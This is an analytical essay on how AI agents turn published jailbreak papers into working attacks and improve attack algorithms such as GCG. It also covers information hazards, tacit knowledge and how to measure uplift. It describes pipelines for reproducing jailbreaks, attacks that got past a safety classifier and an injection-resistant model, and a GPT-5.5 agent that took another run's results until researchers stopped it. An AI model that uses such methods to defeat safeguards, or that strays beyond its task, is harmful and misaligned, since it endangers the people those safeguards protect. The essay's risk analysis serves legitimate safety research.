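# How AI models could misuse published AI research

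## How a research paper can help an attacker

AI researchers publish much of what they learn about how AI systems fail and how to make them fail. This research is dual-use, because a paper that helps an engineer repair a system can also help someone else abuse it. Abuse used to take considerable skill, since an attacker had to understand the paper, write the code it described and debug it. Language models now do much of that work. It is unclear how far this has opened published research, including safety research, to people who could not have used it before.

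*Jailbreak Foundry* (Fang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) presents a system of the same name that turns papers about jailbreaks into working attacks. A jailbreak is an input that makes a model produce what its safety training should make it refuse, such as instructions for a crime. Fang and colleagues built the system because safety tests go out of date when engineers take weeks or months to program each new attack by hand. It runs on research agents, which are language models that read, write code, run experiments and act on the results with little human help. One agent plans, another writes the code, and another checks the code against the plan. They turn a paper into a tested program in 28 minutes on average. Fang and colleagues concede that the system is dual-use, since it may save labour for attackers as well as testers.

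Researchers usually measure how well such a program works by its attack success rate, which is the share of attempts that achieve the attacker's goal, as decided by a stated judge. If the judge finds that 40 of 50 harmful requests drew a harmful answer, the rate is 80%. The judge may be a person or, more often in this literature, another language model with a written rubric. A lenient judge will produce a higher rate from the same answers, so Fang and colleagues kept each original paper's judge where they could. For three attacks whose inventors had used human graders, they substituted GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, which makes those comparisons less exact.

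Attacks also differ in the access they need. A white-box attack needs the model's internals, typically to calculate how a small change to the input would shift the output. A black-box attack needs only the model's answers, which anyone with an account can get. A company that keeps its model on its own servers shuts out most white-box attackers. An open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, run and alter, is exposed to both kinds of attack. If the attacker's own research agent runs on an open-weight model, no company can watch the conversation or close the account.

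### How a model gets hold of a paper, and what it does with it

A paper can reach a model through its training data, through search, or in a library that somebody supplies. Knowledge from training is patchy and stops at the date of the newest training data, but deleting the paper from the web doesn't remove it from the model. Search reaches recent work. *Malicious Repurposing of Open Science Artefacts by Using Large Language Models* (Hashemi, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) gave its models web search so that they could choose among datasets from the literature of 2022 to 2025. A supplied library gives the user the most control. The agents in Jailbreak Foundry get the full text of one paper, along with its authors' code if they released any.

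Arguments about the danger often fail to distinguish three uses of a paper. Reproduction means building a working version of a method from its published description, as Jailbreak Foundry does. Extension means producing a method that works better than the published ones it started from, as a research agent did with attack algorithms in the Claudini project. Repurposing means using research made for a harmless or protective aim to do harm. An editor can recognise the papers that raise concerns about reproduction, since they describe attacks, but almost any paper could be repurposed.

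Hashemi and colleagues picked 51 papers about language processing for their potential for misuse. They then used a role-playing jailbreak to get three 2025 models (GPT-4.1, Grok-3 and Gemini-2.5-pro) to each write one harmful research proposal per paper. One paper presented a benchmark for finding bias in language models, with the aim of making them fairer. GPT-4.1 turned it into a plan for finding the biases that such checks miss and exploiting them in covert manipulation campaigns. All three models produced plausible proposals in every research area the papers covered.

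That is evidence only about planning, because the models imagined the results of their experiments instead of running them. The same three models also graded the proposals and disagreed strongly, with GPT-4.1 generous and Gemini-2.5-pro strict. A fluent plan for misusing a benchmark may still be a bad one, and Hashemi and colleagues conclude that a credible assessment needs human graders.

### Information hazards

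In *Information Hazards* (2011), the philosopher Nick Bostrom defines an information hazard as a risk that arises from the spread, or possible spread, of true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. Because the information must be true, a paper about an attack that doesn't work is not an information hazard in this sense. Bostrom sorts hazards partly by the form the information takes, and three of those forms fit machine-learning papers well.

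A data hazard is specific information that creates risk if it spreads. Bostrom's examples are the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen and the blueprint of a thermonuclear weapon. In AI, the equivalent is the exact wording of a working jailbreak, or the code that runs it. Many jailbreaks consist mostly of their wording, so the planning agent in Jailbreak Foundry copies their templates word for word.

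An idea hazard is a general idea that can enable harm even without details. Bostrom's example is the idea of using fission to make a bomb, which may be all the guidance a well-prepared developer needs. He adds that merely showing something is possible can lead others to work on it. Similarly, a competent programmer could build a jailbreak from a one-sentence description of the idea, such as having one model keep rewriting a request in response to another model's refusals.

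A paper can create an attention hazard by pointing to information that is already public. There are many ways to do harm, and an attacker has to search for the effective ones. Defenders shorten that search when they concentrate on their own worst weaknesses. For example, a benchmark that ranks thirty published attacks by their success against ten models shows an attacker where to begin, even if it contains no new methods.

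Research agents change how serious each of these hazards is. A paper that describes a method but leaves out its prompts and code poses an idea hazard instead of a data hazard, but the omission gives less protection once an agent can write the missing parts. Attention hazards could become more or less serious. An agent that can try every published attack overnight has less need to be told which ones are promising, but each trial costs money, and a short list saves some of it. Bostrom observes that suppression is also risky, because an adversary who notices an attempt at concealment may infer that the secret is valuable.

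Safety research also falls under what Bostrom calls the enemy hazard, in which an adversary grows stronger by obtaining information. His main example is military research, where a rival learns about a country's new weapons through spies, leaks or observation and adds them to its own arsenal. He catalogues these hazards but does not estimate how common or serious the harms are. Whether publication helps attackers or defenders more is a separate dispute.

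### Tacit knowledge

Written information has no effect until somebody applies it, and for most of the history of science this has been harder than it looks. The chemist Michael Polanyi's explanation was that "we can know more than we can tell." The unwritten part of a skill is called tacit knowledge, which Graham Spinardi and Donald MacKenzie define as "knowledge that has not been (and perhaps cannot be) formulated explicitly" (quoted in Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb*).

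The classic example is the TEA laser, a new type that scientists were trying to build when the sociologist Harry Collins followed their work around 1970. He recalls in Physics Today's *Q&A* (2021) that the journals carried very good instructions, but everyone who relied on written articles alone failed. Only people who had spent time in a laboratory with a working laser could build another. They had seen a metal frame that held a large, heavy capacitor close to the top electrode. People who had only the circuit diagram naturally stood the capacitor on the bench, which made the connecting lead too long and its inductance too high for the laser to fire.

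MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995), in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, argue that if design stopped and no new generation learned the craft, nuclear weapons would in a qualified sense have been uninvented. Dennis (2013), in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, recounts how designers at the Livermore laboratory, founded in 1952, had all the written knowledge of their colleagues at Los Alamos but still failed in their first two tests. One explosion was too weak to bring down the tower that held the device. The designers were also trying new materials and techniques, so missing tacit knowledge may not fully explain the failures. Dennis concludes that a lack of tacit knowledge will probably not stop a weapons programme, but makes early failure more likely and adds delay and expense.

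The objection to applying this to machine learning is that a machine-learning method is a program, researchers share their programs, and running a copy takes no hands-on skill. Equipment has replaced such skill before. Dennis describes how PCR, the standard technique for copying DNA, at first worked only in laboratories that had a technician with "golden hands". Then manufacturers built the skill into a machine, and users now need only training on the machine. Shared code might replace skill in machine learning in the same way.

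*RECLAIM* (Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues, 2026) used an AI classifier to examine papers from NeurIPS 2025, one of the field's main conferences. Of the 687 papers that the classifier could fully check, 33% came with code, data and trained weights, and another 44% came with code and data but no weights. Only 13% had public data but no code. The objection is therefore right about sharing, since roughly three papers in four include their code.

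It is less accurate about what sharing achieves. Salunkhe and colleagues chose 100 of the papers, selected one central result from each in advance, and had four AI agents try to reproduce it with limited computing time.

| What the paper's authors released | Share of papers that the best agent reproduced |
|---|---|
| Code, data and weights | 41% |
| Code and data | 27% |
| Data only | 15% |

Code clearly helps, although the three groups contain different papers, which may explain some of the gap. Surprisingly, the agents in the top row failed more often than not, even though they had everything. Much of that seems to come from poor working habits. Failed attempts used an average of only 29% of their computing budget, and the most common mistake was writing out the whole method without checking any part of it against the paper's numbers.

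Three of the four agents ran on open-weight models and none was at the frontier, so the rates probably understate what the best systems can do. But the rates may be too high if the released code was in a model's training data. The test was also stricter than an attacker's would be, because success required matching the published number within a set tolerance, while an attacker only needs a method that works reasonably well. When code and data were available but weights were not, the strongest agent got at least a partial result on 67% of the papers.

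What is missing from the page, then, and where could an agent find it? Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *What Papers Don't Tell You*, take over a classification from Collins and turn it into something they can test. Reproducing a paper requires a long series of decisions about how to implement it, and the tacit ones are those that an agent cannot settle from the paper alone. They fall into three groups according to what does settle them:

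- Relational knowledge is what authors leave out because they assume that readers know the earlier work. The code of the papers they cite supplies it.
- Somatic knowledge is the practitioner's feel for the craft. An agent gets a substitute by running the program, reading the errors and training logs, and correcting the code.
- Collective knowledge consists of the habits of a whole research community, such as the standard ways of preparing data. An agent can infer these from many related implementations.

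On 40 recent papers, an agent with a procedure for each type of tacit knowledge produced programs whose performance differed from that of the official ones by 10% on average. But Li and colleagues count as tacit knowledge only decisions that the full set of code and feedback can settle, so their study cannot show that machine learning has little unwritten knowledge beyond that. It does show that a good part of the field's unwritten knowledge is in other people's repositories and in error messages. A research agent can reach both, whereas nobody could have read the length of the wire in Collins's laser off a screen.

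Written instructions may not be enough for laboratory work in biology. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) credits general-purpose AI with supplying some kinds of hands-on expertise, but the largest public trial, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), found only a modest effect. In the trial, 153 novices had eight weeks in a real laboratory to attempt a series of tasks that model making a virus from its genetic sequence. Of the 77 who had language models as well as the internet, 4 finished the core sequence of tasks (5.2%), compared with 5 of the 76 who had the internet alone (6.6%). Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, which makes sense if they needed to watch someone do the work.

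The people who gain most from a publication are those who can apply it but could not have discovered it. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) calls this range of ability the "Goldilocks zone". Its position depends on what is released. A deep insight mainly helps highly capable groups that had nearly reached it themselves. Code mainly helps less capable people, since experts could rebuild it from the paper, and trained weights help those who cannot afford the training. An AI agent that writes code from a description lowers the bottom of the zone to include people who could never have implemented the method. But if the agent could also have found the method unaided, the top of the zone drops too, and the paper hardly matters.

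### Uplift

Finding out which effect is larger requires measuring uplift, the increase in someone's chance of success that a given paper, model or tool brings. Organisations use the term differently. According to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), the research institute RAND counts any gain in human performance from access to AI, while Britain's AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute) focuses on bad actors carrying out harmful tasks. OpenAI rarely uses the term, and has applied it to the improvement of one model version over another. These uses involve different comparisons, so an uplift figure means little unless its author states the comparison.

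A novice might have the paper, the model, both, or neither. This table uses invented numbers to show the novice's chance of succeeding at some harmful task in each case.

| | Without the paper | With the paper | What the paper adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the model | 1% | 3% | 2 points |
| With the model | 10% | 40% | 30 points |
| What the model adds | 9 points | 37 points | |

The paper raises a novice's success rate by 2 percentage points without the model and by 30 with it. If the two effects simply added up, a novice with both would succeed 12% of the time (a 1% baseline, plus 2 points from the paper and 9 from the model). The other 28 points, which bring the rate to 40%, come from the combination. This could happen if the paper described a method that the novice could not program and that the model could program but would not have invented.

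In *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) prefer to express uplift as a ratio, dividing what people achieve with AI by what they achieve without it. A ratio allows comparison between tasks that are scored differently. It also becomes infinite when the unaided person has no chance of success, which they treat as a warning that the model has made somebody newly dangerous. But ratios can be misleading for judging a paper's effect. In the invented example, the paper multiplies the chance of success by 3 without the model and by 4 with it. Those effects sound similar, but the novice with the model gains fifteen times as many percentage points.

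Suppose an experimenter tests only novices with neither the paper nor the model (1%) and novices with both (40%). The 39-point difference is the combined effect of the paper and the model. If novices with the model alone reached 39%, the paper would have added only one point, and withholding it would have achieved almost nothing. To measure what the paper adds, the experimenter also needs to test novices with the model alone. Someone deciding whether to release a model when the paper is already public needs to compare novices with the paper alone (3%) to novices with both (40%). Testing all four conditions shows whether the paper and the model reinforce each other.

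Both groups in the trial by Hong and colleagues could read anything on the open internet, including published research, but only one group also had a model. The trial is therefore a sound test of what models add, but it can't show what the literature contributes. Even the estimate for models is imprecise because so few participants finished. The data are consistent with the model group succeeding at anywhere from a quarter of the control group's rate to more than two and a half times that rate.

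The person can also make results harder to interpret. Zhang (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, reports that novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate on computer-based biology problems as novices with only the internet. Yet models working alone often beat the novices they were helping. Vaccaro and colleagues ask that every study include an "AI alone" condition, with no human, to catch cases in which the participant merely passes on the model's answer. This differs from the model-only cell in the table, which removes the paper. When a research agent does all the work, no person is involved, and the remaining comparison is between the agent with the paper and the same agent without it.

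Such an experiment is also much cheaper than a trial with volunteers. By the standard formula, an 80% chance of detecting a difference at the 5% significance level requires more than 750 people per group when the success rates are 3% and 1%, but only about 30 attempts per group when they are 40% and 10%. An agent can make those attempts without an hourly wage.

Keeping the cells uncontaminated is harder. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), in its guidance on such studies, notes that control groups in human trials get AI help by accident because search engines now have AI built in. In the model-only cell, the model may have been trained on the paper or be able to find it by search, in which case the experiment will understate what the paper adds. Choosing papers newer than the model's training data and cutting off search removes most of the difficulty. Even then, the model will have been trained on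 the earlier work the paper builds on, so the experiment measures only what one more paper adds to everything already public. That increment will often look small. Shevlane and Dafoe think researchers should not base their decision on it, but should ask what decision they would want the whole field to make.

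## Turning published attacks into working tools

Jailbreak research is unusually easy to reproduce. Many jailbreaks are short programs that send text to a model and read the answer. They require no model training, and a quick test shows whether they work. Fang and colleagues gave Jailbreak Foundry a library of the parts that most jailbreaks share, such as contacting the target model, retrying after an error and recording the results. The library supplies 82.5% of the code for an average attack, and the agents write the rest.

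### From paper to tested program

The system turns a paper into a working attack in five steps:

1. It converts the paper to plain text and fetches the authors' code, if they released a version that runs.
2. The planner reads the whole paper, including the appendices, and writes a specification. This lists the steps of the attack in order, the wording of its templates, and every setting with its default value. Where the paper is vague, the planner takes the detail from the authors' code.
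3. The coder writes the program from the specification, tests it and fixes it until it runs.
4. The auditor compares the program with the specification line by line, without running it. If anything is missing or different, it sends a list of faults back to the coder. The attacks in the study went through between one and five rounds of this.
5. The system runs the finished attack under the original paper's conditions and compares the success rates. If the copy falls more than 10 percentage points short, a longer-running agent looks for the cause and gets one chance to repair it.

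The audit matters because a slightly altered template can weaken a jailbreak without causing any error that a test run would reveal.

The planner, coder and auditor ran on commercial models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI respectively. Their safety training evidently did not stop them from programming attacks in a research setting. Fang and colleagues also tried replacing each one with Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model. With Kimi as the planner, the success rate of the most complex attack they tried fell from 100% to 46%. With no planner it was 94%, so a bad plan was worse than none. Using Kimi as the coder or the auditor never lowered the success rate by more than 8.4 points. For someone limited to open-weight models, understanding the paper was apparently harder than programming the attack. But this experiment covered only three attacks, with one run per variant, and Kimi K2.5 is no longer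 the latest version.

Jailbreak Foundry handles only text attacks that work without full access to the target's internals, so its results provide little evidence about white-box methods, which need that access. It is also vulnerable to prompt injection, because a paper or its code could contain hidden instructions that a model follows against its user's wishes. Fang and colleagues list protection against this as future work.

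### How close the copies come

Fang and colleagues used AI agents to reproduce 30 attacks from 26 papers. The agents could consult the original code for 22 of the attacks and had only the paper's text for the other 8. Attacks took 28 minutes to build on average, and the slowest took 96. In a sample of 12 attacks, the agents used 3.86 million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) per attack, though most of these were stored text that the model reread.

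The copies' success rates differed from the published ones by an average of 5.7 points, and 18 of the 30 copies were within 5 points. The differences ranged from 16 points below the published rate to 20 points above it. On average, the copies' success rates were only 0.26 points higher than the published ones, partly because the errors in each direction cancelled out.

The repair step also raises the average, because it is used only on copies that fall short of the published rates. It ran on six attacks and cut their average shortfall from 16.2 points to 7.6. Without it, the overall average would have been about 1.5 points below the published rates. This bias is small, and most copies work about as well as the originals. Fang and colleagues also compared four copies with the original code by hand and found only minor differences.

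### What the authors' code adds

The eight attacks that agents built from text alone succeeded about 86% of the time, only about 4.5 points below the 90% in the original papers. The 22 attacks with code beat their published rates by about 2 points.

A direct test produced a much larger difference. Fang and colleagues built five attacks twice, once from the paper alone and once with the authors' code as well. The success rate averaged 66.5% from text and 86.3% with code, while the original papers had reported an average of 77.0%. The benefit was very uneven:

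| Attack | Gain from having the code |
|---|---|
| ABJ | 5.2 points |
| EquaCode | 5.3 points |
| SATA-ELP | 10.1 points |
| SATA-MLM | 34.8 points |
| GTA | 48.6 points |

Two attacks account for about four-fifths of the total gain. GTA, which runs over several turns of conversation, has the longest reconstructed program in the collection, at 1,385 lines. According to Fang and colleagues, the code mostly filled in small details that the paper left open, such as default settings and output formats, and added few new ideas.

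The 20-point average is probably too high for a typical jailbreak, since Fang and colleagues chose some of the five attacks because their copies had beaten the published rates by large margins. The 4.5-point shortfall may be too low, because the eight attacks without code were fairly simple, with no program longer than 499 lines. Code seems to add a few points for a simple attack and can add tens of points for a complicated one. Without code, all five attacks still worked on more than half of the requests.

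### Written instructions instead of programs

*Paper2Skill* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that produces a "Skill", a package of written instructions that a general-purpose agent can follow, rather than a new program for each paper. A language model first reads the paper and extracts the attack as an ordered list of operations, noting which details may vary and which passage supports each claim. Ordinary software then checks this record for gaps and converts it into a standard format.

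To use a Skill, an agent reads it together with a harmful request from a benchmark and writes the messages to send to the target. If the attack takes several turns, the agent writes all the messages in advance, so an attack that depends on adapting to the target's replies can't adapt.

Making a Skill took about 33,000 tokens per paper, less than a hundredth of what Jailbreak Foundry used. But each test case then used about 70,000 more, because the agent had to work out how to apply the instructions to a new request. After about 54 cases, a Skill has used more tokens than Jailbreak Foundry needs to write a program, although running that program also uses some resources.

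Wu and colleagues made Skills from 30 papers and tried them on three models from 2026, with 160 cases per Skill on each model.

| Target model | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 90.56% |
| GPT-5.5 | 31.25% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 11.44% |

The same instructions thus succeeded about eight times as often against DeepSeek's model as against Anthropic's. An attack counted as a success if an automated safety classifier labelled the answer unsafe and detected no refusal, which is a fairly low bar.

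It is harder to tell how faithful the Skills are to the papers. In a separate test of six methods, the average success rate was 72.65%, against 72.86% in the original studies, but the averages were close only because large differences cancelled out. One method fell 34 points short of its published rate and another exceeded it by 37.5 points. The average gap, regardless of direction, was almost 17 points, about three times that of Jailbreak Foundry. Wu and colleagues ran each method only once and acknowledge that differences in samples, target responses and judging limit the comparison.

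Wu and colleagues also compared their full system with two simpler versions. One skipped the structured record of the attack, and the other left out the links to supporting passages. The full system succeeded in 87.5% of cases and the others in 62.17% and 69.17%. However, they had built the full system's Skills earlier and cannot confirm that it had the same source text, model settings or budget as the simpler versions. The structure may help, but this comparison can't establish by how much.

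### Which parts of a paper matter

Wu and colleagues then varied the source text. They took nine papers and made Skills from 12 different selections of each, ranging from the abstract to excerpts from across the whole paper. Each selection produced 180 test cases against GPT-4o. These are six of the results:

| Text used to make the Skill | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Excerpts from the beginning, middle and end (24,000 characters) | 60.56% |
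| A structured summary of those excerpts | 53.89% |
| A method paragraph chosen with knowledge of the key facts | 42.78% |
| The first substantial method paragraph | 35.00% |
| The first 24,000 characters of the paper | 33.33% |
| One background paragraph | 32.22% |

With the summary, an agent succeeded almost nine-tenths as often as with the excerpts it was based on. This supports the previous section's worry about idea hazards, since an agent can apparently do a lot with a compressed description. Agents also did far better with excerpts from across the paper than with an equally long passage from its opening, perhaps because the later pages contain the worked examples and templates.

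The last row, at about 32%, may not show how often a model succeeds without the method. The 28-point gap between it and the best excerpts may therefore not be a direct estimate of the paper's uplift. The first 24,000 characters of a paper usually cover the abstract, the introduction and some of the method, yet the success rate with them was only about one point higher than with the background paragraph. Any jailbreak-related text might get a capable model to roughly one success in three.

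But the experiment had no condition without source text, and the background paragraph is a poor substitute for one. The background section of a jailbreak paper usually describes other jailbreaks, so the paragraph could have supplied a usable idea. The models may also have seen the papers in training. Either would make 32% an overestimate of what the models can do without a paper. The figure could also be an underestimate, because a Skill made from an irrelevant paragraph might mislead the agent, just as Kimi's bad plan in Jailbreak Foundry was worse than no plan.

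The judge scored each answer against a fixed criterion and a "source context", without seeing the original harmful request. If that context changed with the selection, some of the differences may have come from the judge. The bottom three rows are also too close to separate, since even 180 fully independent cases would leave a margin of about 7 points either way. The 28-point difference between the background paragraph and the excerpts is too large to dismiss as chance. To find out how much of it comes from the method, someone would need to repeat the test with no source text and with papers too recent for the model to have seen.

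### How well agents reproduce other papers

Agents reproduce other machine-learning papers much less reliably. In PaperBench, an early benchmark, agents had to reproduce 20 papers from the 2024 ICML conference without the original code. The best agent scored 27% and human experts 41%, according to *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (2026). In the more recent trial by Salunkhe and colleagues, which included no frontier models, the best agent scored 15% without code.

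Rerunning a paper's code is a nearly solved task for AI agents when the code works. Salunkhe and colleagues note that recent models have effectively saturated CORE-Bench, a benchmark that tests this. But published code is often incomplete. In *Evaluating the evidence trace of NeurIPS 2025 contributions with agentic code auditing*, Iversen, Nasri and colleagues had an AI system inspect 100 randomly chosen papers. Of these, 87% came with code, but the system could find the code behind every result it traced for only 8%.

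In a much larger public challenge in 2026, 1,221 participants used coding agents to try to reproduce papers from that year's ICML. Abid reports in *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML* that automated judges verified at least one claim in 51% of the 2,226 papers and rated 266 papers (12%) as fully reproduced. Missing materials and small-scale tests limited many attempts, and independent teams reached conflicting results on 242 papers.

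The best recent figures for frontier models come from outside machine learning. *PaperBenchX* (UniPat AI, 2026) contains 93 tasks from fields such as photonics, chemistry and robotics, many of which require specialist simulation software. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra did best. It fully reproduced only 13 of them (14%) but earned 59% of the available marks on average, so a model can get much of the work right even if it rarely achieves a complete reproduction.

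The definition of success can also make a result sound much more impressive than it is. In *Coding-agents can replicate scientific machine learning papers* (2026), agents worked on four papers three times each and matched all 158 of the targets they had recorded. But the division of a paper into targets changed from run to run, and the agents were instructed to continue until every target matched.

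Agents reproduce jailbreaks far more successfully than the average paper, even by a strict standard, since 60% of the copies in Jailbreak Foundry came within 5 points of the published rate. This is partly because jailbreaks need so little computing. In the trial by Salunkhe and colleagues, scores fell as the experiments became more expensive to run, even though the agents had plenty of budget left. Those agents also claimed 128 successful reproductions, while the auditor confirmed only 73. An agent building a jailbreak can check its work more easily, because the target's answers show whether the attack is making progress. General reproduction rates therefore probably understate how easily agents can rebuild these simple attacks.

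Incomplete papers may also be getting easier for models to understand. In *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research*, Falck, Sabri and colleagues (2026) trained a small open-weight model to direct a larger coding agent, GPT-5.5, in reproducing figures from papers. On their test papers, the pair scored 8% higher than GPT-5.5 alone and 6% higher than Claude Opus 4.8. The small model's job resembles the planner's job in Jailbreak Foundry, which Kimi did badly. Falck and colleagues did not test attack papers, but their result suggests that training can improve this skill without a larger model.

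### From a benchmark success to misuse

The danger of a faithfully reproduced attack depends on how well the original works, and most of the published success rates in Jailbreak Foundry were for GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which are now old. Fang and colleagues also ran all 30 attacks against ten models under identical conditions. The average success rate was 78.8% on GPT-3.5 Turbo and 74.5% on GPT-4o, but only 29.5% on GPT-5.1 and 9.1% on gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI. All ten models date from 2025 or earlier. The Paper2Skill results are more relevant to current systems, and they also show low success rates on GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, although OpenAI and Anthropic have since released stronger models.

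These averages are reassuring only if an attacker picks a method at random. Against GPT-5.1, the 30 attacks had success rates from 0% to 94%. Half of them failed completely against gpt-oss-120b, yet one succeeded 82% of the time. Someone with the whole collection can try every attack on a few requests and keep the best. Easy reproduction of many attacks is therefore more worrying than any single copied attack, because a model has to resist all of them.

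It is less clear what the attacker gains from a success. GPT-4o judged the answers in Jailbreak Foundry's standard tests, and the safety classifier judged them in Paper2Skill's comparison of three models. An answer can be unsafe by the classifier's definition and still be vague, wrong or no better than a web search. Wu and colleagues cite earlier work showing that a model that stops refusing does not necessarily give specific, useful help. They also instruct the agent to keep its test cases synthetic and local, so some successes may concern invented material with no use outside the test. The success rates don't show whether the answers would help someone cause harm, and neither study had experts check this.

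Neither study gave the system to a novice, so they don't measure how much it would help a person. Working code was already public for 22 of the 30 attacks in Jailbreak Foundry, and a competent programmer could have run it. The agents would help most with attacks that had no public code and for people who can't program. Fang and colleagues have released their system, so a later user would not have to build the library or design the agents' instructions.

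Speed may matter most just after publication. Against GPT-5.1, two attacks from late 2023 never succeeded, while two versions of an attack from October 2025 succeeded 90% and 94% of the time. Age doesn't always make an attack useless, since one from October 2024 still succeeded 78% of the time. But if developers fix many weaknesses over time, a system that can rebuild a new attack in half an hour gives its user longer to exploit it before the fix. Developers can also rebuild the attack that quickly to test whether their own model is vulnerable.

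## Improving on published attacks

An AI agent that can run a published attack can also extend it by changing it, measuring whether the change helped, and continuing from the better version. Copying an attack gives its user only what its inventors already had, but extending it could keep old papers useful to attackers after developers have fixed the weaknesses they describe.

Such an agent may write attack prompts itself, such as messages that persuade another model to answer a harmful request, or it may write an attack algorithm, a program that searches for prompts by calculation or by trial and error. A prompt often works only for one request on one model, but an algorithm can produce new prompts for many requests, including on models its author has never tried.

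### Attacks found by calculation

The best-known attack algorithm is Greedy Coordinate Gradient, or GCG, which Andy Zou and colleagues published in 2023. It looks for a suffix, a short string of tokens that makes a model comply when it follows a harmful request. The attacker chooses the reply they want, typically an opening in which the model agrees to help, and starts with an arbitrary suffix. The algorithm then repeats three steps:

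1. It measures how likely the model is to give the wanted reply.
2. It uses the model's internals to calculate a gradient, which estimates how that likelihood would change if a different token stood at each position in the suffix.
3. It tests a batch of promising replacements and keeps the best one.

The second step makes GCG a white-box attack, but Zou and colleagues found that some suffixes they had calculated on open-weight models also worked on commercial models whose internals they couldn't see. The suffixes usually look like gibberish.

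GCG and its successors measure progress by a number called the loss, which they try to make as small as possible. If the wanted reply consists of the tokens t₁, t₂ and so on, and the model has read the context c and the suffix x, the loss is

L(x) = −log p(t₁ | c, x) − log p(t₂ | c, x, t₁) − …

The loss is zero if the model is certain to give the wanted reply, and it rises as the reply becomes less likely.

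### An agent that rewrites the algorithm

*Claudini* (Panfilov, Romov et al., 2026) tested whether an agent could improve on GCG and related methods. It used an autoresearch loop, in which a research agent repeatedly proposes a method, measures its score and builds on the result. In most of the experiments, the agent was Claude Opus 4.6, running in Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code. The agent received working versions of 33 methods published between 2019 and 2026, along with their scores.

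In each round, the agent read the existing methods and results, wrote a new algorithm, ran it within a fixed computing budget and used the outcome to plan the next one. It could draw on every new method in later rounds. Panfilov and colleagues could step in if the agent got stuck or started to game the score, but otherwise it ran unattended.

The first target was GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, an open-weight OpenAI model that classifies messages as safe or unsafe, so a company can use it to filter a chatbot's messages. The attack had to make the filter skip its reasoning and pass a harmful message as safe. The agent developed its methods on a single harmful request. On 40 new requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, the best older method got past the filter 47.5% of the time. The agent's best methods from two separate runs succeeded 75% and 80% of the time.

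This comparison probably overstates the agent's advantage. Panfilov and colleagues chose the winner of each run by its success on the same 40 requests, which favours methods that did well by chance, and they don't mention tuning the older methods for this test. Still, the difference between 19 requests and 32 is large enough that some of it is probably real. Even when an attack gets past the filter, the model behind it may refuse.

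The second experiment was meant to produce general-purpose algorithms. The agent had to make small open-weight models output ten random tokens. Random text has no meaning to exploit, so a method can succeed only by searching well. Panfilov and colleagues used Optuna, a standard program for finding good settings, to run 100 trials on each of 25 of the older methods. The agent's sixth method beat the best of those 2,500 trials, and its 82nd had roughly a tenth of that trial's loss.

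The advantage was smaller on new targets. The 82nd method had an average loss of 1.85 across five models, two of which the agent had never worked on, compared with 2.51 for the best tuned older method. On two of the five models, at least one tuned older method did better than the agent's.

Panfilov and colleagues then tried the best of these algorithms on Meta-SecAlign-70B, whose developers had trained it to resist prompt injection. They hid an instruction in text the model should have treated as untrusted, and counted an attack as successful if the model output one fixed, harmless word instead of doing the user's task. The agent's best methods succeeded in all 50 cases, compared with 82% for the best tuned older method. The agent had never worked on this model or on prompt injection. Panfilov and colleagues describe the target as unrelated to the three models used in development, although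 one of those was Llama-2-7B, an earlier Meta model.

It was the algorithm that transferred here. It still had to calculate each suffix from the internals of the model under attack.

The results did not depend on Anthropic's model. Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model, produced a method with a loss of 0.24 on new random targets, compared with 0.26 for Opus 4.6, and its method also reached 100% on Meta-SecAlign-70B. GPT-5.5's best method reached 92%. The agents ran on ordinary subscriptions costing $20 to $200, although each run also needed five data-centre graphics processors. Kimi K2.5 had planned poorly in Jailbreak Foundry, where it had to turn a paper into a specification, whereas Kimi K2.6 started from working code in this loop.

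### What the earlier methods contributed

Panfilov and colleagues also tested how much the agents' results depended on previous research. They ran the loop on the random-token task with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5, each under two conditions. The agent received either all 33 earlier methods and their results, or only GCG, though it could still use the internet. The table shows the lowest loss each agent reached on its practice targets, using the small model Qwen2.5-7B.

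| Agent | Given only GCG | Given all 33 methods |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2.12 | 0.12 |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.03 | 1.06 |

The loss formula adds up all ten tokens, but these figures are probably averages per token. Guessing at random among the roughly 150,000 tokens in Qwen's vocabulary would give a loss of about 12 per token, and several of the weakest methods scored close to that. If the figures are averages, Opus's best method without the library gave each target token a typical probability of 12%, and its best method with the library gave 89%. For GPT-5.5, the probabilities were about 0.2% and 35%.

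With a loss of 0.12 per token, the model has about a 30% chance of producing the whole ten-token reply. With a loss of 2.12, the chance is less than one in a billion.

This comparison is direct evidence that the literature helps attack agents, because the agent, task and scoring stayed the same while access to earlier methods changed. Most studies of attack agents have no such comparison. The best older method reached a loss of 1.41 after tuning. Both agents achieved a lower loss than that with the library, but neither matched it without the library.

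The test probably understates how much agents benefit from the literature as a whole, because they could still draw on it in both conditions. GCG is a published attack, and both models' training data presumably included others. In the condition without the library, Opus also found a published method called Probe Sampling online and downloaded a second model to run it. GPT-5.5 mostly kept adjusting GCG's settings. At one point its agent noticed that a Claude run was using the same processors, looked up Claude's solutions and tried to build on them. Panfilov and colleagues stopped the GPT-5.5 run and restarted it from an earlier point.

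However, the library stored each method as working code in a common format, with a score that showed how good it was. An agent with 33 papers and no code would have had to implement and score the methods first. Jailbreak Foundry automates that kind of work, but not for white-box attacks. The agents without the library were also not told to search for earlier methods, so adding one sentence to their instructions might have narrowed the gap.

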